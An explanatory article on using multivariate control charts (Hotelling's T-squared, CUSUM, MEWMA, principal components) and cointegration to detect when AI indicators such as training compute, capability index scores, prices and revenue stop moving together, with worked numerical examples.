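# Control Charts and Cointegration Tests for Detecting When AI Indicators Stop Moving Together

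## What does it mean for AI indicators to move together or diverge?

An indicator series is a quantity measured repeatedly over time. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) track how much computation goes into new models, how well the models do on tests, what they cost to use, and how widely people use them. In recent years, most of these series have risen together while prices have fallen. Two or more series diverge when they depart from their previous relationship.

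Engineers have long used formal tests to detect divergence in factory instruments, and economists use them on series such as income and consumption. People still make most judgements about AI by looking at charts. Can a formal test detect divergence between AI indicators sooner, or more reliably, than a careful reader of charts?

### Four kinds of indicator

The usual example of a compute indicator is training compute, the number of calculations used to produce a model. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their day, at 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. A common capability indicator is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmark tests into one scale. The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024.

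Analysts measure cost by tracking the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that this price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. An older estimate from Epoch AI, with data to March 2025, ranged from 9× to 900× a year depending on which task and performance level the analyst picked. Adoption is the most loosely defined of the four indicators. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026, favours revenue because it is the hardest measure to game. The revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8× in the first months of 2026.

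Causal links between these series give us reason to expect them to move together. A developer with more chips can train larger models, and larger models have tended to score higher. Better models bring in revenue, which, as Todd notes, pays for more compute. Falling prices make AI affordable to more customers, according to Epoch AI. These links are not fixed, because better software can raise capability without more chips, and it also lowers prices.

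A relationship between indicators may change for reasons that analysts can foresee. Frontier training compute grows 5× a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The ratio between the two doubles annually, which cannot go on for long. Epoch AI expects that once the top laboratories hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production, which could slow growth in both capability and revenue.

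### What the ECI and the time horizon measure

Single benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks. The ECI gets round this by stitching together 41 of them, as Epoch AI describes, with a method from exam scoring that makes students comparable even when they sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

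1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 145.4 and slope 0.21, Epoch AI expects a model at 140 to score 25% and one at 150 to score 72%. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to those two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations among its uses.

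The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that length was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, which is usually several times less than a person needs. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on its task suite. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are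 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Why analysts take logarithms

A quantity that multiplies by a constant factor g each year follows y = y₀ × gᵗ. On an ordinary chart it looks flat for years and then nearly vertical. Its logarithm, log y = log y₀ + t × log g, plots as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A 5× year adds 0.7 on a base-10 log scale and a 2.5× year adds 0.4, regardless of the starting level.

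This matters as soon as two series grow at different speeds. Anthropic's spending on compute rises 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Take two invented series with those rates, A and B, both starting at 1, and let B slow to 2× a year after year 4:

| Year | A | B | A − B | log A | log B | log A − 1.262 × log B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
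| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.602 | 0.477 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 1.204 | 0.954 | 0 |
| 3 | 64 | 27 | 37 | 1.806 | 1.431 | 0 |
| 4 | 256 | 81 | 175 | 2.408 | 1.908 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 162 | 862 | 3.010 | 2.210 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 324 | 3,772 | 3.612 | 2.511 | 0.44 |

The plain difference A − B grows rapidly from the start, although the relationship doesn't change for four years. The last column stays at zero until B slows, then climbs by 0.22 a year, which means that A rises above the level implied by its old relationship with B by a further factor of 1.67 each year. (The multiplier 1.262 is log 4 divided by log 3.) The last column is therefore the one to monitor, but any two series that each grow steadily will produce a column of zeros, even if they are unrelated.

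Taking logs also limits the effect of some measurement errors, because an error that multiplies every reading by the same factor shifts the log line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, equal steps on the log scale are not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A change in the slope of the log series could therefore come from the scale rather than from a change in the pace of progress. The ECI needs no logarithm, because steady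 progress on it has been roughly linear since late 2024.

### Series that settle and series that wander

Monitoring an indicator first requires describing its normal variation. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering) set a new ECI record, and Epoch AI publishes their scores with a fitted trend line. The deviations from that line have a mean (average) of zero because Epoch fitted the line to these same models. Their variance, the average squared deviation, is about 1.1. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is also about 1.1 points and gives the typical distance of a record from the line. GPT-5 Pro deviated most, scoring 2.2 points below the line in October 2025. Correlation measures how two series vary together. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 1 when both tend to be above their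 means at the same time.

A stationary series is one whose mean, variance and dependence on its own past do not change over time. An integrated series wanders with no tendency to return to a fixed level or trend line, but its changes are stationary. For example, if you toss a coin repeatedly and score each toss as 1 for heads and -1 for tails, the scores are stationary and their running total is integrated. The total's standard deviation is 10 after 100 tosses and 100 after 10,000.

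Suppose a developer does one unusually large training run. If later runs keep growing from the new height, the log of training compute wanders like the coin total. If growth pauses until the old trend line catches up, the series is stationary around its trend. The ordinary control chart used in factories compares each reading with fixed limits, and it is designed for a series with a stable normal state. On a wandering series, it will eventually raise alarms even when nothing has changed. Wandering series also look correlated surprisingly often when they have no connection.

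### Three kinds of divergence

Sometimes a single reading breaks the usual pattern. In spring 2026, Todd read Claude Mythos's score on Anthropic's own version of the ECI as six months of progress in two. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch's version, possibly because Anthropic's includes more coding and more multi-step tasks. Todd also suspected that the training run was unusually large, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. If so, capability rose above its trend while its relationship with compute held, and a test of both series might correctly have shown no break. The Mahalanobis distance and Hotelling's T-squared can be used to check single readings. They measure how unusual a set of simultaneous readings is, given how the series normally vary together.

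A gap can also widen slowly, with no single reading that stands out. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task length at 80% success extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google for work inside those companies. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam argues that the gap is growing every month. The comparison is open to dispute, since one side is a projection and in-house work is messier than benchmark tasks. It is easier to accept that index scores and practical work can differ. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the group's standard for an employee. Cumulative charts suit slow gaps. A CUSUM adds up successive deviations, and a MEWMA (multivariate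 exponentially weighted moving average) averages several series with more weight on recent readings. In both, small deviations in the same direction build up until they are detectable.

The remaining kind is a lasting change in one series' growth rate. The ECI frontier rose 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen 14 a year among reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in three of four capability measures. The exception was an index built on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, but this index had only about a year of earlier data in which to find a change. Economists call such a lasting change a structural break and have tests for it. For integrated series, they use cointegration, the property that some linear combination of the series is stationary. They monitor the cointegration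 residual, which is the gap between one series and the value implied by its estimated long-run relationship with the others.

Nobody can be sure what kind of divergence they are seeing while it is happening. The rental price of compute had been falling by about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the four months to spring 2026. This put it about 46% above the level implied by the earlier trend, and Todd could not tell whether the rise was temporary or the start of a new trend. A change in growth rate may look like a single odd reading at first and like a widening gap later.

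### False alarms and delay

Every formal test needs an alarm limit. A false alarm is a signal when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time between a real change and the signal. A tighter limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

The ECI figures illustrate the tradeoff between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. Suppose that records scatter around a known trend with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and that growth jumps from 6 points a year to 14. The frontier then rises above the old trend by 8 points a year. It crosses a limit three standard deviations above the trend after about five months, and a limit two standard deviations above it after a little over three months. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a reading exceeds the higher limit by chance about once in 740 readings, and the lower limit about once in 44.

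Control limits should be wider when the trend is uncertain, as real trends are. For a record set in the first week of November 2026, Epoch AI projected a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. Even if the trend doesn't change, one record in ten should fall outside such an interval, which at the recent pace of records would produce a false alarm roughly every year and a half.

Nobody knows the equivalent figures for a person reading charts. Todd weighed benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and compute prices, concluded that it was too early to tell, and named the next one or two big releases as something to watch. Other readers interpret the same data differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3× to 3×, according to the summary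 in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart with other trend lines and thought that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched it quite well. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check much further.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) monitors AI's economic effects through twelve series, including output growth, interest rates and electricity generation. For each series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, simulates the later values that ordinary variation would produce, and counts a reading at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence of transformation. In July 2026, two series met that standard, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw nothing decisive.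 If the twelve series were independent and nothing had changed, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one reaching the 95th percentile. The lab could also miss a change because it compares each series only with its own past. Two series could stay within their normal ranges while the relationship between them broke.

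## How does Hotelling's T-squared flag an unusual combination of readings?

Hotelling's T-squared (T²) can be large even when each reading in a set is ordinary on its own, because it accounts for how the series normally vary together.

### From one series to several

For a single series, z measures how many standard deviations a reading is from the mean. It equals the reading minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

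At their recent pace, frontier training compute grows by 0.175 a quarter on a base-10 log scale and the top ECI score grows by 3.5 points. Suppose, for illustration only, that quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 0.04 for compute and 1 point for the ECI, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. In quarter A, compute grows by 0.235 and the ECI by 5 points, so both readings are 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In quarter B, compute again grows by 0.235, but the ECI gains only 2 points, which is 1.5 standard deviations below its mean. About 13% of readings lie at least this far from the mean, so neither series looks unusual on its own chart in either quarter.

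If the two series were unrelated, the squared distances would simply add up, and both quarters would score 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. With a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

For quarter A, T² is (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19, or about 2.4. For quarter B, it is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19, or 45. When the readings follow a normal distribution with known parameters, T² for two series exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time. Quarter A is well below that limit. A value as high as quarter B's would occur by chance about once in six billion quarters.

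The reason is that two closely correlated series leave little room for a gap between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the two standardised readings has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Quarter B's difference is 3, or 6.7 of those standard deviations, and 6.7 squared is 45. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | T² for +1.5 and +1.5 | T² for +1.5 and −1.5 |
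|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 90 |

For any number of series, the formula is

T² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄).

Here x is the list of current readings and x̄ is the list of their means. S is the covariance matrix, a square table with each series' variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The covariance of two series is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. Multiplying by the inverse matrix S⁻¹ is like dividing by the variance when there is only one series, but it also accounts for the correlations. The square root of the result is the Mahalanobis distance.

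P. C. Mahalanobis set out this distance in *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics* (1936). He applied it to body measurements and showed that castes in Bengal had intermarried a good deal, despite the accepted rules. Harold Hotelling worked out the distribution of T in 1931. He introduced T to quality control during the Second World War through a study of bombsights, part of which was published in 1947.

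Hotelling's *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* (1951) describes testers who dropped sample bombs and measured how far each one missed along the flight path and across it, then had to decide which misses were large enough to call the bomb defective. Sideways errors were distinctly larger than errors along the path, and there were signs of a small correlation between them, so normal bombs fell in an ellipse. An ellipse that contains 99% of normal bombs has a smaller area than a circle around the target that contains the same share. Defective bombs scatter widely, so they are less likely to land inside the ellipse by chance and pass as normal. Hotelling noted that this holds for a very large class of defects, though not for all.

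Every point on such an ellipse has the same T². In the compute and ECI illustration, the correlation of 0.9 shrinks the 99% ellipse to 44% of the area it would have if the series were uncorrelated. Quarter B lies outside the smaller ellipse but would lie inside the larger one.

*Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, analyses real data from 20 groups of four measurements on two product characteristics with a correlation of about 0.92. Separate charts for the two characteristics showed nothing wrong. The T² chart flagged groups 10 and 20, in which the two characteristics departed from their usual relationship.

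### The calibration period and the alarm limit

In practice nobody knows the true means and covariances, so the analyst estimates them from a calibration period. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2007), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, describe two phases. In Phase I, the analyst checks whether the calibration readings were in control, meaning they varied only as a normal process would. In Phase II, the analyst compares each new reading with the estimates from Phase I.

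The two stages need different limits. For single readings on p series, with m calibration points, the limits are as follows:

- For the calibration points themselves, the limit is (m − 1)²/m times the upper 1% point of a beta distribution with parameters p/2 and (m − p − 1)/2.
- For new readings, it is p(m + 1)(m − 1)/(m(m − p)) times the upper 1% point of an F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom.
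- If the true parameters are known, it is the upper 1% point of a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom.

A calibration point helps to set the mean and covariances against which the analyst judges it. It pulls both towards itself, which holds its T² down. A new reading has no such influence, and errors in the estimates tend to inflate its T², so it needs a higher limit. The difference is large when data are scarce. With four series, which is the number needed to cover compute, capability, cost and adoption, the 1% limits are:

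| Calibration points | Limit for calibration points | Limit for new readings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.0 | 126 |
| 12 | 8.2 | 41.7 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 23.8 |
| 30 | 11.2 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 12.7 | 14.7 |
| Parameters known | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The square root of each limit for new readings is the Mahalanobis distance at which a reading triggers the alarm. That distance is 3.6 when the parameters are known, 4.4 when they are estimated from 30 calibration points, and 6.5 when they are estimated from 12. With quarterly readings, 30 points take seven and a half years to collect and 12 take three years.

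Ignoring this penalty also raises the false-alarm rate. An analyst who applies the chi-squared limit of 13.3 after 12 calibration points will see a false alarm on about 16% of new readings instead of 1%. After 30 points the rate is still about 4%. Hotelling's team drew its first charts with chi-squared limits, and he later found the error appreciable even though the calibration sample had 256 degrees of freedom.

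Even the F limit gives a 1% false alarm rate only on average, across all the calibration samples the analyst might have drawn. If the analyst's one sample happens to understate the normal variation, false alarms will stay too frequent for as long as that sample is used. *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* (Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues, 2006) notes that many evaluations of control charts still assume known parameters. *Properties of the T2 Control Chart When Parameters Are Estimated* (Champ, Jones-Farmer and Rigdon, 2005) studies how charts with F limits perform and gives corrected limits for people who cannot get a large sample.

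All of these limits assume that readings are normally distributed and do not depend on earlier ones. The illustration therefore uses quarterly growth instead of levels, although growth rates can also depend on their own past.

### Finding the series responsible

A T² alarm gives only a total. In 1995, Mason, Tracy and Young showed how to split that total into independent parts, one for each series taken in a chosen order. The first part is the squared standardised reading of the first series. The second measures how far the second series lies from the value expected from its usual relationship with the first. Each later part measures the next series in the same way against all the series before it.

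In quarter B, compute contributes 1.5² = 2.25. For a compute reading of +1.5, the usual relationship predicts an ECI reading of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. The actual reading of −1.5 is about 6.5 of those standard deviations too low, which contributes 42.75 when squared without rounding. The total is 45, and nearly all of it comes from the departure from the usual relationship. Starting with the ECI instead gives the same two numbers, so the split shows that compute and capability have stopped moving together but not which of them is behaving abnormally.

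Lee (2018) applied the method to water quality in *Identification of the out-of-control variable based on Hotelling's T2 statistic*, using five measurements and 30 calibration samples. One later sample had a T² of 26.1, above the 1% limit of about 23.1. None of the five measurements was unusual alone, since their separate terms were all about 2 or less, against a limit of 7.85. However, the term for phosphate given pH was 9.3 and the term for pH given phosphate was 8.9, both above their limit of 8.2. Phosphate and pH tended to rise together in the calibration data, but in this sample phosphate was above its mean and pH was below.

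The number of terms grows quickly because each ordering of the series gives a different split. Four series have 24 orderings and 32 distinct terms, and five series have 120 orderings and 80 terms. Mason and colleagues later proposed checking single series first, then pairs, and stopping once the remaining series look normal together. With this shortcut, Lee needed only 25 terms to identify phosphate and pH.

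A procedure published by B. J. Murphy in 1987 gave a different answer for the same water sample, attributing the signal to four of the five measurements. It adds series one at a time, always choosing the one that accounts for the most T². Lee also compared the methods in a simulation with three series, shifting the mean of the first by three standard deviations. When the correlations were 0.2, the full decomposition identified the shifted series in 74% of trials, the shortcut in 73% and Murphy's procedure in 65%. When the correlations were 0.8, the figures were 99.8%, 86% and 0.8%, so Murphy's procedure is a poor choice for closely linked indicators. The figures for the full decomposition probably overstate its accuracy, though, because Lee counted a success whenever any term involving the shifted series crossed its limit, even if the method would also have flagged other series.

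### Charts of principal components

Factories may record hundreds of variables, many of them near-copies of one another. Engineers often replace these variables with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the original series, ordered by how much of the variation each captures. They keep the first few components and compute T² from those alone. A second statistic, the squared prediction error, or Q, measures what these components miss by summing the squared differences between the actual readings and the readings reconstructed from the kept components.

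The compute and ECI illustration has two components. One is proportional to the sum of the standardised readings and captures 95% of the variation, and the other is proportional to their difference and captures the remaining 5%. Suppose the analyst keeps only the first. In quarter B the readings are +1.5 and −1.5, so their sum and T² are both zero. The most abnormal quarter in the example therefore looks average on the T² chart, although its Q is 4.5.

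*Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) gives the usual approximate limit for Q:

Q limit = θ₁ × [1 − θ₂h₀(1 − h₀)/θ₁² + z√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁]^(1/h₀), where h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²).

Here θ₁ is the sum of the variances of the discarded components, θ₂ is the sum of their squares and θ₃ is the sum of their cubes. For a 1% limit, z is 2.33. The illustration has one discarded component with a variance of 0.1, so h₀ is one third and the limit is 0.66. Quarter B's value is almost seven times the limit. An engineer who uses both charts treats a reading as faulty if either chart signals.

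*Multivariate Control Chart*, from the software company JMP, gives a larger example with simulated data on 13 daily measurements of printed book covers. Three components explain over 94% of the variation. JMP changed the correlations at observation 51 and the means at observation 81. The T² chart on the three components did not signal the change in correlations, and it signalled the change in means at observation 85. The residual chart, a scaled version of Q, detected the change in correlations immediately and also detected the change in means.

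Practitioners then look at how much each original variable contributes to T² or Q. A large contribution suggests where to look but doesn't establish the cause, since some variables contribute more than others even in normal conditions. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) therefore gives each contribution its own limit, taken from its distribution in normal conditions.

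With only four indicator series, an analyst has little need to reduce their number, but principal components are still useful for separating two kinds of change. T² on the main component would show whether the AI indicators as a group are growing unusually fast or slowly, and Q would show whether they have stopped moving together.

### Where T² misleads

T² does not show the direction of a departure. In the illustration, it is 45 whether compute runs ahead of capability or capability runs ahead of compute, although the two cases would mean very different things for AI forecasts. T² also rises when both series surge together. If both were three standard deviations above normal, T² would be 9.5, just over the limit, even though the relationship between them had held. An analyst should therefore report the signs of the separate terms along with the alarm. If only one direction matters, monitoring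 the gap in that direction is better. A one-sided 1% test on the gap between the two standardised readings signals at 2.3 standard deviations, while T² for two series needs 3.0. Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*, note that some cumulative charts, which suit small persistent shifts, can also target a known direction.

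Errors in S matter more when the series are closely correlated, because inverting the matrix magnifies them. If 12 calibration quarters show a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.97. Quarter B would have a T² of 14 at the lower end and 160 at the upper end. If there are no more calibration points than series, S cannot be inverted. The best remedy is more data, followed by dropping series that nearly duplicate others. Another option is regularisation, which blends S with a simpler matrix. In the example, giving 10% weight to a matrix with no correlations would lower the correlation from 0.9 to 0.81 and quarter B's T² from 45 to 24. The F limit would then no longer apply, so the analyst would have to find a new limit by simulation.

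A change in correlation can cause an alarm, although alarms are usually interpreted as a shift in the means. If the correlation between compute and ECI growth fell from 0.9 to 0.5 while both means stayed the same, about one quarter in five would exceed the 1% limit. Someone looking for divergence would want to detect this change, but could easily mistake it for a slowdown in capability. The usual remedy is a second chart that tracks the covariance matrix. The simplest version, which the textbook chapter demonstrates, plots the determinant of S, a single number for the overall spread. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos warn that very different correlations can give the same determinant. For instance, the determinant is 0.19 both for two standardised series with a correlation of 0.9 and for two uncorrelated series with variances of 0.44.

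Determinant charts also need several readings per period, but AI indicators usually supply only one. The literature review *Statistical Monitoring of the Covariance Matrix in Multivariate Processes* (2020) includes charts that work with single readings. A regression method by Kalagonda and Kulkarni separates shifts in the mean from shifts in the relationship and gives their direction.

Outliers in the calibration period can stretch the covariance matrix so much that neither they nor later outliers look unusual, which statisticians call masking. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows this with the malic acid and proline content of 59 Italian wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances revealed three mild outliers, while a robust method revealed eight. The outliers also distorted the ordinary estimate of the correlation between the two substances,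 which was −0.37, compared with a robust estimate close to zero (0.10). With all 13 measured substances, seven wines stood out clearly under the robust method and none under the ordinary one.

Small calibration samples make masking worse. With 12 calibration points, no point can have a T² above 11²/12, or 10.1, however extreme it is. An analyst who screened these points against the chi-squared limit for four series, 13.3, could never find an outlier.

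One remedy is to clean the calibration data by hand. The textbook chapter removes groups 10 and 20 and recalculates the limit, which group 6 then exceeds, so it is removed too. In the process, the correlation rises from 0.92 to 0.95, which makes the chart more sensitive to later gaps. An analyst can go too far by deleting every awkward point, so the chapter advises looking for the cause of each one. Hotelling likewise told testers to leave out any bombs they knew were defective. For AI series, the equivalent might be a quarter in which a developer changed how it reported revenue.

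The minimum covariance determinant, a robust method that Hubert and colleagues describe, requires no such judgement. It searches for the subset of readings, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. An algorithm starts from a random subset, computes every reading's distance from it, keeps the closest readings and repeats until the determinant stops falling. It does this from many random subsets and keeps the result with the smallest determinant. The final estimates leave out readings that lie too far from the chosen subset.

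The robust method is less precise on clean data. With two series and a core of half the readings, its variance estimates are only 6% as efficient as the ordinary ones, or 45.5% after a final weighting step. Hubert and colleagues recommend having more than five times as many readings as series, which means more than 20 quarters of data for four quarterly indicators, and suggest a regularised version for smaller samples. An analyst with 12 quarters of data on four AI indicators therefore has too few for the standard robust method, even though a single odd quarter can distort estimates most in small samples.

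## How do cumulative charts catch slow divergence, and how long do they take?

A T² chart uses only the latest set of readings, so a gap that stays small every quarter may not cross the chart's limit for years. Cumulative charts are better at catching such gaps because they also use past readings.

### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. The simplest way to accumulate evidence is to add up every deviation from the mean, but Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains why that fails. Even when nothing has changed, the total wanders like a running total of coin tosses, so no fixed limit suits it. The CUSUM therefore subtracts a small allowance k from each reading and restarts at zero whenever the total turns negative:

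C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

Here zₜ is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations from its mean. The chart signals when C⁺ exceeds a threshold h. While the series is in control, the allowance k keeps pulling the total back towards zero, and the total keeps rising only if readings average more than k. Analysts usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. A mirror-image sum detects downward shifts.

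In the compute and ECI illustration, the natural thing to chart is the gap, meaning standardised compute growth minus standardised ECI growth, divided by the gap's own standard deviation of 0.45. Here is an invented run of ten quarters with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Quarter | Gap z | z − k | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
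| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

The chart signals in quarter 10, although no reading reaches two standard deviations. It also gives a rough date and size for the change. The sum was last at zero in quarter 3, so the estimated start is quarter 4. Since then, the gap has averaged 0.5 + 5.3/7, or 1.26 standard deviations. If compute growth is normal, the ECI is gaining about 2.3 points a year less than usual.

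The estimated date of the change can be wrong by several readings. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, charts 15 simulated readings whose mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth. The CUSUM signals at the twelfth reading, but it was last at zero at the first, so the same rule dates the change to the second reading, six too early.

### How long detection takes

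A chart's speed is usually measured by its average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations until it signals. A good chart has a long ARL when nothing has changed and a short one after a real shift. The table compares a CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) with a three-sigma chart, which signals when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Most of the run lengths come from the textbook chapter, and those for shifts of 0.25 and 0.75 come from JMP. The last two columns convert the run lengths to years, assuming quarterly data.

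| Shift (standard deviations) | Three-sigma ARL | CUSUM ARL | Three-sigma, years | CUSUM, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 93 | 116 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | 70 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 39 | 9.5 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM cuts the mean detection delay from 11 years with the three-sigma chart to 2.6 years and gives fewer false alarms. Individual delays vary a lot. The three-sigma chart would miss one in ten such shifts for about 25 years or longer.

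Even 2.6 years is a long delay for AI, since the ECI trend among reasoning models is only a little over two years old. The CUSUM detects larger changes sooner. With the invented scatter of one point a quarter, it would take about a year to detect a fall in ECI growth from 14 points a year to 6, which is a shift of two standard deviations.

An analyst who suspects a change has already happened can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. Lucas and Crosier showed in 1982 that this head start shortens the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average run before a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

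### Charts for several series

If the analyst knows which way the series will diverge, one CUSUM is enough. Bersimis and colleagues describe a method by Healy that combines the series into the single quantity most sensitive to the expected shift. If compute growth holds and ECI growth slows, that quantity is 0.9 times the standardised compute reading minus the ECI reading, almost the same as the gap. Hawkins suggested a version for when one series has shifted but the analyst doesn't know which. It predicts each series from all the others and runs a CUSUM on each prediction error. Economists apply similar cumulative sums to cointegration residuals.

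When the direction is unknown, the chart has to accumulate whole sets of readings. Crosier's multivariate CUSUM (1988) keeps a running total G with one entry per series. Each quarter it adds the new deviations and measures the length of the result as a Mahalanobis distance:

Cₜ = √[(Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − x̄)].

If Cₜ is no more than k, the total resets to zero. Otherwise the chart multiplies every entry of the total by (1 − k/Cₜ), which shortens it by k. The chart signals when the remaining length exceeds h. Crosier also tried a simpler scheme that runs an ordinary CUSUM on the Mahalanobis distance of each reading, but it performed worse. A distance is never negative, so opposite deviations in successive quarters add up instead of canceling.

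The MEWMA replaces the running total with a weighted average. Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, found that its run lengths were similar to those of multivariate CUSUMs. With a weight r between 0 and 1, the average and the charted statistic are

wₜ = r(xₜ − x̄) + (1 − r)wₜ₋₁

M²ₜ = ((2 − r)/r) × wₜᵀ S⁻¹ wₜ.

An average varies less than a single reading, and the factor (2 − r)/r corrects for this. At r = 0.1, the factor is 19.

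Suppose compute grows by 0.193 on the log scale and the ECI by 3.05 points every quarter. Both readings are only 0.45 standard deviations from their means, but in opposite directions. T² is about 4 every quarter and never reaches 10.6, the limit that gives one false alarm in 200 quarters. Crosier's total grows by about 1.5 a quarter when k is 0.5. The MEWMA statistic is 0.8 in the first quarter, 2.8 in the second and 5.7 in the third, then crosses its limit of 8.66 in the fourth, when it reaches 9.1.

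The weight r sets how much the chart relies on recent readings. At r = 1, the MEWMA is the T² chart. At r = 0.4, the latest two readings make up 64% of the average, and at r = 0.1 they make up 19%. A small r suits small shifts, because averaging over many quarters removes more noise, but it responds more slowly to a large jump. *Designing a Multivariate EWMA Control Chart* (1997) recommends how to choose the parameters based on run lengths, including worst-case ones.

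For four series, simulations by Lowry and colleagues that *Multivariate Control Charts* reproduces give the following run lengths for r = 0.1. The size of the shift is its Mahalanobis distance:

| Shift | T² ARL | MEWMA ARL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 200 | 201 |
| 0.5 | 138 | 34.7 |
| 1 | 60.9 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

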